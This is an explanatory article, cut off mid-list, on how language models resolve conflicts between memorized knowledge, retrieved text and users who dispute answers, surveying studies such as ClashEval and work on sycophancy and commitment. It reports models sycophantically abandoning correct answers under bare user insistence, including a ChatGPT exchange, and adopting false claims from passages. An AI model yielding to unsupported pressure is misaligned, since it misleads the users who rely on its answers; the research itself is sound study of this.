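# How language models weigh retrieved evidence against memorized knowledge when a user disputes a claim

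## Memorized knowledge, retrieved text and a disputed answer

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer factual questions. When a user rejects an answer, the model can keep, replace or withdraw it in its next reply. That reply depends on what the model learned in training, what text the system has fetched from documents or the web, and what the user wrote. Research on the first two is mostly called "knowledge conflicts" research, while research on the third is called "sycophancy" research, after a model's excessive readiness to go along with its user. Both areas of research apply when a model looks up a disputed answer again.

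Suppose a user asks a model when the bridge in a small town opened, and the model answers 1932. The user says this is wrong but gives no reason. The model searches the web and finds a local-history page that gives the date as 1934. This doesn't settle which date is correct. The model may have memorized the wrong date, or the page may have confused the opening with a later ceremony. The user may have grown up beside the bridge, or may only be testing whether the model will change its answer.

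### Where the answer comes from

The first answer, 1932, came from the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can answer from its trained weights alone, with no supporting text in the prompt. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers (billions in most current models) that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is also called memorized knowledge, and an answer that rests on it alone is a closed-book answer. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), traces conflicts between memorized knowledge and outside text to the fact that the weights stay fixed after training while the world changes. A memorized answer can therefore become outdated if it concerns something that may change, such as the name of a company's chief executive, but not if it concerns a fixed fact such as a bridge's opening date.

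Everything else reaches the model through its context, which is all the text it receives for a reply: the conversation so far, retrieved passages and the results of any tools. Retrieval-augmented generation is the standard way to add outside evidence to the context. A retrieval program searches a large collection for the few passages that best match the question, and the system adds them to the prompt. In the simplest arrangement, this happens once, before the model answers. A model with a search tool writes its own queries and can search at any point in the conversation, including after the user objects. Rechecking is a new search made after the objection, before the model concedes or keeps its answer. In both arrangements the weights stay the same, so the fetched page adds 1934 to the context without removing 1932 from the weights. For this reason, Xu and colleagues regard conflict as inevitable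 with retrieval.

### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues sort knowledge conflicts into context-memory, inter-context and intra-memory conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark for contradictions between an AI agent's stored memories and its written procedures, still uses these categories unchanged.

In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of a model whose memory has Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services, while a passage in its context reports that Matt Garman took over in June 2024. The memory is out of date, so the model should follow the passage. A conflict can also arise because somebody has put false information on the web or into the conversation, and then the model should rely on its memory. Xu and colleagues criticize many proposed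 remedies for ignoring this difference. Some train models to follow the context and others train them to distrust it, but Xu and colleagues think it is a mistake to do either blindly.

An inter-context conflict is a disagreement between two or more passages in the same context. It is common even for simple questions. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) took about 1,500 questions that an earlier dataset had marked as unambiguous, fetched up to ten Google results for each, and asked annotators to note what answer each result supported when read on its own. For about 25% of the questions, at least two results supported different answers, and for 10% there were three or more answers. One answer had the support of at least half the results in only 29% of the conflicted questions. The annotators still mostly chose the most common answer.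 They also relied on sources they trusted and on common sense, and less often on which page was newest. The 25% figure is rough because only one annotator judged each question. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, agreement on whether a conflict existed was 0.615 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Intra-memory conflict occurs entirely within the model's weights. The model gives different answers to questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently. For instance, the training text may have contained both dates for the bridge. Liu and Roth note that models often answer the same question differently in different languages. Few people have studied this kind of conflict; *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies, compared with numerous ones on context-memory conflict. Intra-memory conflict matters for disputes because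 an objection makes the model answer again from a changed prompt, so some answers that change after an objection might have changed anyway.

The user's own words are also part of the context. If the user had written "it was 1934", that claim would have contradicted the model's memory, as the web page did. A user who insists on 1930 while the page gives 1934 creates an inter-context conflict. The objection in the bridge exchange is odder because it rejects an answer without offering another.

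### Correction, capitulation and abstention

A dispute is a user turn that rejects the model's answer, with or without reasons. If the model then gives up that answer, it has made a concession. Some concessions are better than others, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from counting them all together. A concession is a correction if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, a capitulation if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and an abstention if the model withdraws its answer without giving another, for example by telling the user that it cannot confirm a date.

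*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes a real exchange in which ChatGPT abandoned a correct answer after a student repeatedly insisted on another, though the student's quoted messages gave no argument for it. The statistics exercise was about the null hypothesis, the default assumption that a test tries to reject. The correct choice was (b), that two groups have the same mean. ChatGPT gave (b) several times, even directly after the student insisted on (a). When the student then sent the question again, unchanged, ChatGPT apologized and chose (a). It went back to (b) on a further resubmission. The student repeated that the answer was (a), and the exchange ended on (a).

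Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight open models trivia questions, disputed the answers, and sorted the replies into holds, flips (capitulations), recoveries (corrections) and abandonments (abstentions). Counting flips and abandonments together could reverse the result of a comparison. In 50% to 99% of the abandonments, depending on the case, the model reacted to how the user had phrased the objection and never returned to the question, so these replies were not real abstentions. The models were small, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so the rates are a poor guide to the large commercial systems of 2026, but the outcomes still need to be counted separately when testing those systems.

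Newer models also capitulate. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, by confronting them with assertions after their first answer, 32,270 times in all. A control condition without any assertion accounted for answers that would have changed anyway. After adjustment for that control, capitulation ranged from about 6 percentage points in the firmest model to about 73 in the weakest, a far wider spread than the models' accuracy on the original questions (41% to 69%). The firmest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also had the lowest rate of correction, at about 15 points. Grok 4.6 capitulated almost as rarely and corrected itself considerably more often. A model that never changed an answer would never capitulate, but it would be useless to a user who had caught it in a mistake.

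*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines factual sycophancy as a model's movement away from the answer it would otherwise give and towards a mistaken belief that the user states without support. Capitulation is a related term, but it depends only on whether the abandoned answer was right. A model can therefore capitulate without any sycophancy, by following a well-written page that is wrong.

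### Four cases and a good reply in each

The model's first answer and the retrieved passage can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. In each, the model has answered 1932 and the user has objected.

| True date | First answer | Retrieved passage | A good reply | The failure to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Right | Right (1932) | Keeps 1932 and cites the passage | Giving way to the user although memory and passage agree |
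| 1932 | Right | Wrong (1934) | Keeps 1932, mentions the page with 1934 and explains why it carries less weight | Capitulating to the page |
| 1934 | Wrong | Right (1934) | Replaces 1932 with 1934 and names the page as the reason | Defending the old answer |
| 1930 | Wrong | Wrong (1932 or 1934) | Treats the date as unsettled, searches further or abstains | Swapping one error for another, or taking a repeated error as confirmation |

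The model does not have the table's first column. In this exchange, the page contradicts the model's answer, which rules out the first case. In each of the other three, the model has the same memory of 1932, the same page with 1934 and the same unhappy user, so it cannot tell them apart. Likewise, a page that repeats the model's own error looks just like a page that confirms a right answer. The table can therefore be used to grade replies afterwards, but not as an instruction.

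Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a revision by the support available when the model makes it, regardless of whether the new answer is true. Blaming a model for following good evidence to a wrong answer, or crediting it for accepting an unsupported assertion that happens to be correct, would mean judging it on information it did not have.

*Who's Who* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions with conflicting sources, recommends that models tell users about a conflict instead of settling it by their own built-in biases. This is sensible advice for the bridge, where a reply that gives both dates and their origins would serve the user in any of the three ambiguous cases. But the model still has to weigh the evidence, because the reply must either put one date first or present the two as equals. Presenting a well-attested date as equal to one from a single carelessly written page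 would also mislead the user.

### Bayes' rule as a standard

Bayes' rule gives an exact account of how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Its odds form is the easiest to use here. Write A for the first answer (1932), B for its rival (1934) and E for a new piece of evidence:

odds of B against A after E = odds of B against A before E × P(E if B is true) / P(E if A is true)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the evidence would turn up if the rival answer were true than if the first answer were. Evidence that would turn up equally often either way has a ratio of 1 and should not shift belief toward either answer.

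If 1932 and 1934 are the only possible dates, and the model's prior confidence (the probability it gives its closed-book answer before it sees any evidence) is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 for 1932. Now a source that is right 80% of the time gives 1934. The probability of this is 0.8 if the true date is 1934 and 0.2 if it is 1932, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in favor of 1934. The odds are now 9 to 4, or about 69% for 1932. The model should keep its answer, but with less confidence, and mention the source.

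A second source, equally reliable and independent of the first, also gives 1934. Its ratio is also 4, so the odds of 1932 fall to 9 to 16. That is a probability of 36%, so the model should concede.

If the second page merely copied the first, the odds stay at 9 to 4 and the model should keep its answer. A copy gives 1934 whenever the original does, whatever the true date, so its likelihood ratio is 1 once the model has the original. Ten copies would not change the odds. Counting copies as new evidence is a mistake, and people make a similar one when a chatbot flatters their theories. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who applies Bayes' rule correctly but is misled because the chatbot picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis and the user counts them as independent evidence.

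The same arithmetic applies to the user's objection. If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, an objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, however firmly the user states it. If they object more often to wrong answers, the objection is some evidence that the answer is wrong, but how often they do so is an empirical question.

When the odds that the original answer is right are 9 to 16, conceding is the right policy, yet 36 of every 100 such concessions would give up a right answer. Those 36 would count as capitulations if judged by outcome, even though conceding was reasonable given the evidence. Some capitulations are therefore not enough to show that a model is misjudging anything, and a useful test has to compare concessions after right answers with concessions after wrong ones.

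The result also depends on the restriction to two dates. If there were five possible dates and errors fell evenly on the wrong ones, a source would give 1934 only 5% of the time when the true date was 1932. The ratio would be 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, and a single source would be enough to overturn odds of 9 to 1. Real errors seldom spread so evenly, because writers copy from one another and similar dates are easily confused.

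Shapira and colleagues use the rule as a standard for judging whether a given revision is warranted. It does not describe what goes on inside a language model. They point out that the model's initial confidence and a source's reliability are usually unknown in ordinary conversation, and that earlier studies often found models departing from Bayesian benchmarks. *BASIL* (2025) uses the same idea to measure sycophantic shifts separately from rational responses to new information, without needing to know the true answer. It found that how much harm sycophancy does depends on whether the model already revises its beliefs too much or too little.

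### How often users check or dispute an answer

In most experiments, researchers stage the dispute. The best evidence on how often disputes arise unprompted comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from two public collections of real conversations that run to 2025. In 368,644 of them, the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's message engaged with it. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these.

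The study counts a message as checking if the user asks for evidence, the grounds of a claim or confirmation without offering a competing answer, as in "Are you sure?" A message counts as challenging if it contests the answer, asserts an error or proposes a correction, even if it also asks for evidence or confirmation. Any other message that engages with the answer counts as accepting, even if the user doesn't express agreement. A dispute, as the term is used here, corresponds to a challenge. Experiments often define disputes more loosely. For example, Aamir and Bin Adil used "Are you certain about that?" as one of their standard pushbacks, but Biswas and Lin would class it as a check.

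They give no overall split between checks and challenges, but they do report how often each followed other user responses. After a user accepted an answer, the next message was a check 8.2% of the time and a challenge 10.1% of the time. After a challenge, the next message was another challenge 34.6% of the time. Most of that persistence seems to reflect the kind of conversation more than the order of turns, since shuffling the turns within each conversation preserved about three quarters of it. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged in more than 70% of those exchanges. Technical help and information seeking produced far more of these highly sceptical conversations than writing tasks did.

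The answers seldom gave users much to check. Nearly a third (31.9%) referred to research, experts or reports, but only 1.33% included a web address. The first figure comes from word matching, which produces false positives, and the saved transcripts may have lost links that users saw on screen, so the real gap is probably smaller.

The 28.7% figure also has weaknesses. A language model assigned the labels, and a single human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels in a sample of 200 each, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed. The figure also leaves out anything users did outside the chat. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, most commonly by looking up further information online. A user who does that and then continues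 the chat appears in the transcripts to have accepted the answer.

The labels do not record whether the user was right, which is the larger gap when estimating how much an objection should count as evidence that an answer is wrong. The likelihood ratio of an objection depends on how often users object to wrong answers and how often they object to right ones, but the transcripts show only the combined rate.

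## How firmly a model holds its memorized answer

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before an objection by the objection's likelihood ratio. For a language model, the odds before the objection depend on its prior confidence in its closed-book answer. In the bridge example, the model could keep 1932 against one page that is right 80% of the time because its prior confidence was 90%. At 75%, the odds would start at 3 to 1 in favor of 1932, the same page would lower them to 3 to 4, and the model should concede.

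Prior confidence is easy to confuse with its causes. A model tends to be more confident in a fact that its training text stated often or always stated the same way, but it can also be confident about something it never read. Prior commitment, which means that the model has already given its answer in the conversation, is separate from confidence and can make the model keep an answer in which it had little confidence.

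### Measuring prior confidence

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the provider makes these probabilities available, researchers can average them over the tokens of an answer. They can also ask the same question many times. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, collected 50 or 100 answers to each multiple-choice question and computed their entropy:

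H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the model's answers that were option a. The entropy is 0 bits if every answer is 1932, 0.47 bits if 90% are 1932 and 10% are 1934, and 2 bits if the answers are split evenly over four dates.

Asking the model for a confidence score takes the least compute. These scores are often inaccurate, but *When to Trust Context* (2025) found that very high ones were informative. Questions that GPT-4o answered reliably under repeated sampling clustered at scores of 0.95 and above.

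All of these methods measure how strongly a model favors an answer, which can differ a lot from how likely the answer is to be right. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose full training text is public, which let the study separate questions about material in that text from questions about later events. On material from the training text, the largest version (32 billion parameters) chose its most common option in 90% to 95% of repeated attempts and was right 80% to 83% of the time. On later events, it chose its most common option about 79% of the time but was right only about 44% of the time. Some of that drop in accuracy comes from the choice of questions, since Ye and colleagues had removed every later-event question that any of the models could answer without seeing the options.

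### ClashEval

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how a model's confidence in its prior answer affects its use of a retrieved passage. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the passage to varying degrees. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and made three false versions of each name. For example, they changed "Bob Green" to the plausible Rob Greene, the invented Bilgorn Grevalle and the absurd Blob Lawnface. Each model answered first without the passage and then with it.

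One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no passage to read. It adopted the passage's figure when that was 30 mg, but also when it was 45 mg, which is 50% too high. It kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Across the whole dataset, the model followed the passage less often the further the passage's answer was from the model's own.

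For three models, Wu and colleagues also had access to token probabilities. They measured a model's prior confidence in each closed-book answer by averaging the log probabilities of its tokens, then sorted the answers into ten bands. In all six subject areas, models followed the passage less often when their prior confidence was higher. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so when prior confidence was 10 percentage points higher, models followed the passage 1 to 4.5 points less often. This effect is weak, since even on the steepest slope, a model certain of its answer would follow the passage only 45 points less often than a model with no confidence in its answer.

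The benchmark also compared context bias, the error of giving up a right answer for a wrong passage, with prior bias, the error of keeping a wrong answer when the passage is right.

| Model (2024 or earlier) | Context bias | Prior bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 15.7% | 2.1% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 20.1% | 2.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 24.5% | 3.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 | 26.4% | 2.1% | 50.0% |
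| GPT-4o | 30.4% | 2.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | 2.8% | 53.9% |

Each bias in the table is half the rate that Wu and colleagues report for that kind of case alone. When only GPT-4o's own answer was right, it adopted the false one from the passage 60.8% of the time. When only the passage was right, it kept its own answer 4.1% of the time. Every model in the table adopted a false answer from a passage much more often than it kept its own false answer when the passage was right.

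Token probabilities also overstated the models' accuracy. Llama 3 gave its closed-book answers an average probability of 73%, but only 23% of them were right. The probabilities were still useful as ranks. Wu and colleagues ranked each closed-book answer against the model's other closed-book answers, did the same for the answers given with a passage, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, though its prior bias also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. GPT-4o had therefore been choosing between its answers less accurately than its own probabilities allowed. None of these rates carry over to everyday searching, because Wu and colleagues deliberately filled the dataset with errors.

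### Confidence when the user objects

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models when the contradiction came from a user. Each model chose among four options, and the user then suggested a fifth, which was always wrong. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to the user's suggestion 5.5% of the time when it had given the same answer in every sample, and 21.9% of the time when its answers had varied. The difference was nearly as large in business (13.9% and 29.9%) but almost absent in medical diagnosis (16.6% and 18.1%). Llama 3.3 70B showed the largest difference, from 7.0% to 77.2% in economics.

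Guo and colleagues classify switches at zero entropy as pure sycophancy, since the model's earlier answers showed no uncertainty that could explain them. This gives a reasonable upper limit on sycophancy in these cases, but a model could give 50 identical answers and still have some uncertainty too small to appear in the sample.

A model's confidence in its first answer is also hard to improve on as a predictor of whether it will abandon that answer. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the user's challenge gave no information, much like "Are you sure?". The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to help predict which answers the model would abandon. The probe improved on first-answer confidence when the researchers cut the model's replies short, but added nothing when the model could reply in full.

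Repeating a contradiction doesn't always change a model's answer. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) followed a question in a prompt with more and more copies of one sentence asserting an answer. Some predictions flipped almost at once, some only after many copies, and some never. The explanation lies in attention, the part of the model that combines information from earlier text by taking a weighted average of it. As the number of copies grows, the average over the repeated text approaches a limit, so the probabilities of the next token do too. Hu and colleagues prove this for a common model design, under assumptions that include an unlimited context. Whether the model eventually gives the repeated answer depends on the question and the model.

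### How often and how consistently the training text gave a fact

The idea that models resist contradiction more on facts they saw often in training goes back to experiments on world capitals in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). The researchers paired every country with every wrong capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", then asked the model for the country's capital. The more often the names occurred in the training text, the less often the model repeated the false capital.

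Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 of them, but no effect in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts so firmly that frequency stops mattering. They also suggest that the frequency estimates may be wrong, since these came from general word counts instead of the models' actual training text.

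They also found that some small models only seemed to defer to the false statement. These models could not name the author of any book in the test even without the false statement, so they had no memorized answer for it to override.

Wording mattered more than frequency. When a plain question followed the false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital 0.0% of the time. When the same false statement was followed by "Of course, the capital of Poland is", with the relevant country filled in, the rate was 95.0%. These were raw text prompts without chatbot formatting, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how the model behaves in conversations. But they do show that no single number describes how firmly a model holds an answer, because the number depends on the prompt's wording.

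Frequency also doesn't capture how varied the training text is. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught new facts to two Qwen3 models. When training only repeated a single sentence stating the fact, accuracy on newly written questions was 26 to 28 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. When training also included restatements, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Varied wording therefore seems to help a model use a fact. This is separate from "consistency", which in research on knowledge conflicts refers to whether versions of the fact contradict each other.

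### The effect of having already answered

In a dispute, the model's first answer is already in the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, isolated the effect of seeing that answer by hiding it in half of their trials. They asked a model for the latitude of a city, offered two options, and recorded its choice and confidence. In the next turn, they showed the model either its first answer or "xx" in its place, gave it advice supposedly from another language model of known accuracy, and asked for a final answer.

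After contrary advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 39.2% of the time when it could see that answer and 85.0% of the time when it could not. Its knowledge and the advice were the same in both cases, so the difference came from seeing the answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model. Across all kinds of advice, it then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also held on to answers they could see.

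Seeing its own earlier answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points. Bayes' rule doesn't justify this increase, because a model's earlier answer gives it no new information about a city.

Gemma also overreacted to contrary advice. With two options, an adviser that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin flip, so its advice should not have changed Gemma's confidence. Gemma still gave up most hidden answers that it held with less than 77% confidence. When the adviser was right 70% of the time, Gemma should have switched only if its confidence was below 70%, but its actual threshold was 96%. On average, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule.

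The two errors shift confidence in opposite directions. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. Commitment to the visible answer therefore countered the model's overreaction to criticism, whether or not that answer was right. A search agent could likewise stick to its earlier wrong answers if they remain in its context.

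### The three-regimes study

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested commitment on newer models with a conversation much closer to a dispute. He argues that earlier studies disagreed about whether models trust documents because they tested different situations, which he calls regimes. In the first, the model sees a document and nothing draws attention to its memorized answer. He expects the outcome here to depend mainly on the document's quality, based on earlier work that compared passages with a swapped name to fluently written counter-evidence. In the second, the model is already drawing on its own answer when it sees a document that contradicts it, and he expects the outcome to depend mainly on how well the model knows the fact. In the third, the instructions tell the model whether to use the document or its own answer, and he expects the outcome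 to depend mainly on those instructions.

He took 450 questions from PopQA, which covers subjects of widely varying popularity, and divided them into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Subjects in the most obscure group had 27 to 373 views, and those in the most famous group had 2,893 to 492,490. For each question, he randomly picked a false answer of the same type and put it into one sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film.

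Each model first answered the question without seeing the false sentence. In one condition, it then saw the false sentence and the question in a new conversation. In the two-turn condition, the conversation began with the question and the model's original answer. The user then said that a new source disagreed, presented the false sentence and asked the question again. In a separate test with 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction for the model to rely on its own knowledge. The table shows the share of cases in which each model adopted the false answer.

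| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Obscure subjects, after its own answer | Famous subjects, after its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
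| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

DeepSeek's low figure after its own answer is partly due to evasion, since a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

Reminding a model of its answer had less effect. When the prompt put everything in one message, including the words "You said" and the model's answer, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time and Claude 94.2%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that an answer counts as a commitment for these models only if it appears in the conversation as their own turn. This fits the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, but his comparison is less clean because only the two-turn prompt included a warning that a new source disagreed, and that warning alone may have made the models more careful.

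Many of the answers the models kept must have been wrong, because without any document they answered only 40% (DeepSeek) to 62% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly. With the single-message reminder, a model's resistance to the false answer had little to do with whether its own answer had been right. Llama adopted the false answer 83.0% of the time when its own had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right, but the other four models showed no reliable difference.

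#### Popularity as odds

For the two-turn condition, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression for each model, relating the odds of adopting the false answer to the logarithm of the subject's page views, a measure of fame. The coefficients ranged from −0.38 to −0.50. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the odds fall by about 32% to 39% each time page views increase by a factor of about 2.7.

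Claude's coefficient was −0.39. If Claude adopts the false answer about an obscure subject 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1), the odds fall to about 7.7 to 1, or 89%, for a subject with ten times the views. With a hundred times the views, they fall to about 3.1 to 1, or 76%, so Claude is still more likely than not to adopt the false answer about a much more famous subject. Gemini's coefficient of −0.50 is the least certain of the five, and it loses statistical significance if evasive replies count as a separate outcome.

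Jeripity Venkata then compared this effect, which he calls strength, with consistency, which he calls uniqueness. He measured consistency by how seldom people had edited the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The two measures were unrelated (correlation −0.002), and only popularity predicted which answers the models kept.

Consistency may still matter despite this result. The edit counts cover everything in an entry, so they include updates to a politician's office even when the question is about his father. Most of the questions also concern stable facts, such as who directed a film or wrote a book, for which a high edit count mainly reflects how active the editors are. Jeripity Venkata notes that earlier work on changing and disputed facts found that changeability was a better predictor than popularity.

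#### What instructions change

Instructions had the largest effect in the study for most of the models. When instructed to use only the document, all five adopted the false answer every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, the rate for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini fell to between 6% and 12%. Fame still mattered under this instruction. Claude's rate was 11.8% for obscure subjects and zero for famous ones. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4 likewise followed passages less often when invited to use its judgment than when told to adhere strictly to them.

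A model that repeats a false sentence may therefore still have its memorized answer but treat the sentence as the text the user wants an answer from. This makes the 99.1% for Claude less alarming as a measure of gullibility, but a user who wanted the truth and didn't think to say so still gets a false answer. The instruction to use the model's own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors, so the warning may explain part of the effect.

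#### Limits of the study

One independent researcher conducted the study. Its false evidence consists of single sentences, whereas retrieved pages are longer and may name sources or give reasons. The scoring program looked for matching words of at least six characters, so it may have missed some short surnames. The discussion of the results also mistakenly gives GPT-5.5's rate for famous subjects as 94.6%, which is the rate for obscure ones.

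A more serious problem is that some of the random false answers were absurd. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and another named a director of *Breaking Bad* who had died decades before the series began. A model can reject such a sentence without having memorized the right answer, as long as it has memorized something about the subject, and models have memorized more about famous subjects. Some of the apparent firmness about famous facts may therefore come from detecting that the false answer is impossible. After Jeripity Venkata removed 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the sentence shown alone, the effect of fame was less than half as strong, though still statistically significant.

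### Famous facts that have changed

When a fact cannot change, it is rational for a model to resist contradiction more if the fact is famous. Training data usually contains more about the director of a famous film than about the director of an obscure one, so the model's memory is more likely to be right and changing its answer should take stronger evidence. For seven in ten famous subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted a bare false claim that had no source, so if anything they resisted too little.

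The situation is different if the fact may have changed since training. Fouilhé and colleagues mention the men's football World Cup, which Argentina won in 2022 and Spain won in 2026 by beating Argentina in the final. A model whose training text ended in 2025 will have been trained on many statements that Argentina are the world champions. A user might ask it in October 2026 who the champions are, and then dispute its answer.

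The probability that the memorized answer is still right has two parts:

P(right now) = P(right when training ended) × P(unchanged since then)

Fame raises the first part, perhaps to 99%. The second is the chance that Argentina won again in 2026. If the model estimates that chance at one in five, it should be only about 20% confident in its answer before it sees any evidence or objection. Those are odds of 4 to 1 against Argentina, so a reasonably reliable page that names Spain should be enough to change its answer to Spain.

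To work this out, the model needs today's date and the fact that the title is contested every four years. It cannot get the date from how often or how consistently it read about Argentina's victory. OLMo 2 gave steady but mostly wrong answers about events after its training, which suggests that a model's confidence may not fall enough by itself. PopQA's questions are mostly about facts that do not change, so the popularity coefficients cannot show whether current models become easier to correct when a famous fact is out of date.

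## How the coherence of a passage affects whether it is believed

The three-regimes study used single false sentences, but a retrieved page usually makes several statements, which can support or contradict one another. Coherence is how well a passage's statements fit together and support its answer, whether or not that answer is true.

Suppose a user asks who designed the bridge in the small town. The model answers Clara Holm, which agrees with this passage:

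> Clara Holm designed the bridge while she was the county's only woman engineer. Her father, the mason Peder Holm, cut its stones, and people still call it Holm's Bridge.

A researcher who wants to create a conflict can replace the designer's name and leave the rest alone:

> Victor Lang designed the bridge while she was the county's only woman engineer. Her father, the mason Peder Holm, cut its stones, and people still call it Holm's Bridge.

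The researcher can also rewrite the whole passage to suit the new name:

> Victor Lang designed the bridge in his last year as county engineer. His brother, a mason, cut its stones, and people still call it Lang's Bridge.

Both altered versions give the same answer, but only the first still has pronouns, a father's surname and a bridge name that point to Holm.

Coherence is different from plausibility, relevance and truth. Plausibility is how well a claim fits what the reader already believes. If the rewritten passage named Julius Caesar as the designer and changed the other details to match, it would be coherent but too implausible to believe. A well-written history of the town's fish market would be coherent and plausible but irrelevant to the question. The rewritten passage could also be invented, and the clumsy one could be right about the designer if an editor had corrected the name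 without updating the rest of the page.

### Swapped names

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by changing the answers in supporting passages. For questions whose answer was a person, place, organization, date or number, their program replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model given that passage still answered Germany.

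The researchers trained versions of T5, a text-generating model that predates ChatGPT, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. The version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the swapped-in answer more than half the time and returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time. The version trained on news questions returned to the original answer up to 75% of the time. The remaining replies gave neither answer.

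Longpre and colleagues concluded that such models rely too much on memory. But much of this stubbornness came from the question-answering training. They measured it with the memorization ratio, which leaves out third answers:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + swapped-in answers)

For the Natural Questions version, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set but only 1.5% on test questions whose answers had not appeared there. The ratio was also higher when the training passages came from a poorer search program. Those passages often lacked the answer, so training did less to teach the model to rely on them.

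The edits themselves also affected the models' answers. When the program replaced a name with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", T5 still gave a third answer, matching neither name, at least 15% of the time. The researchers judged the new answer a grammatical fit in 84% of the same-type swaps, compared with 98% of the original passages. But grammar is a much weaker test than coherence, since a sentence can be grammatical and still incoherent, like the one about Taiwan.

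### Passages written from scratch

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, a paper first released in 2023, suspected that models could easily spot such edits and distrusted the passages for that reason. They therefore had a model write complete passages against its own answers, in five steps:

1. They asked a model a question without giving it any evidence and had it write out the background to its answer. Asked for the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for example, a model might name Demis Hassabis and describe how he founded and led the company. They dropped questions that the model did not answer.
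2. They picked a rival answer, such as Jeff Dean, and had ChatGPT write a passage in support of it. When the model's own answer about a person, place or work had been wrong, the rival was the correct answer.
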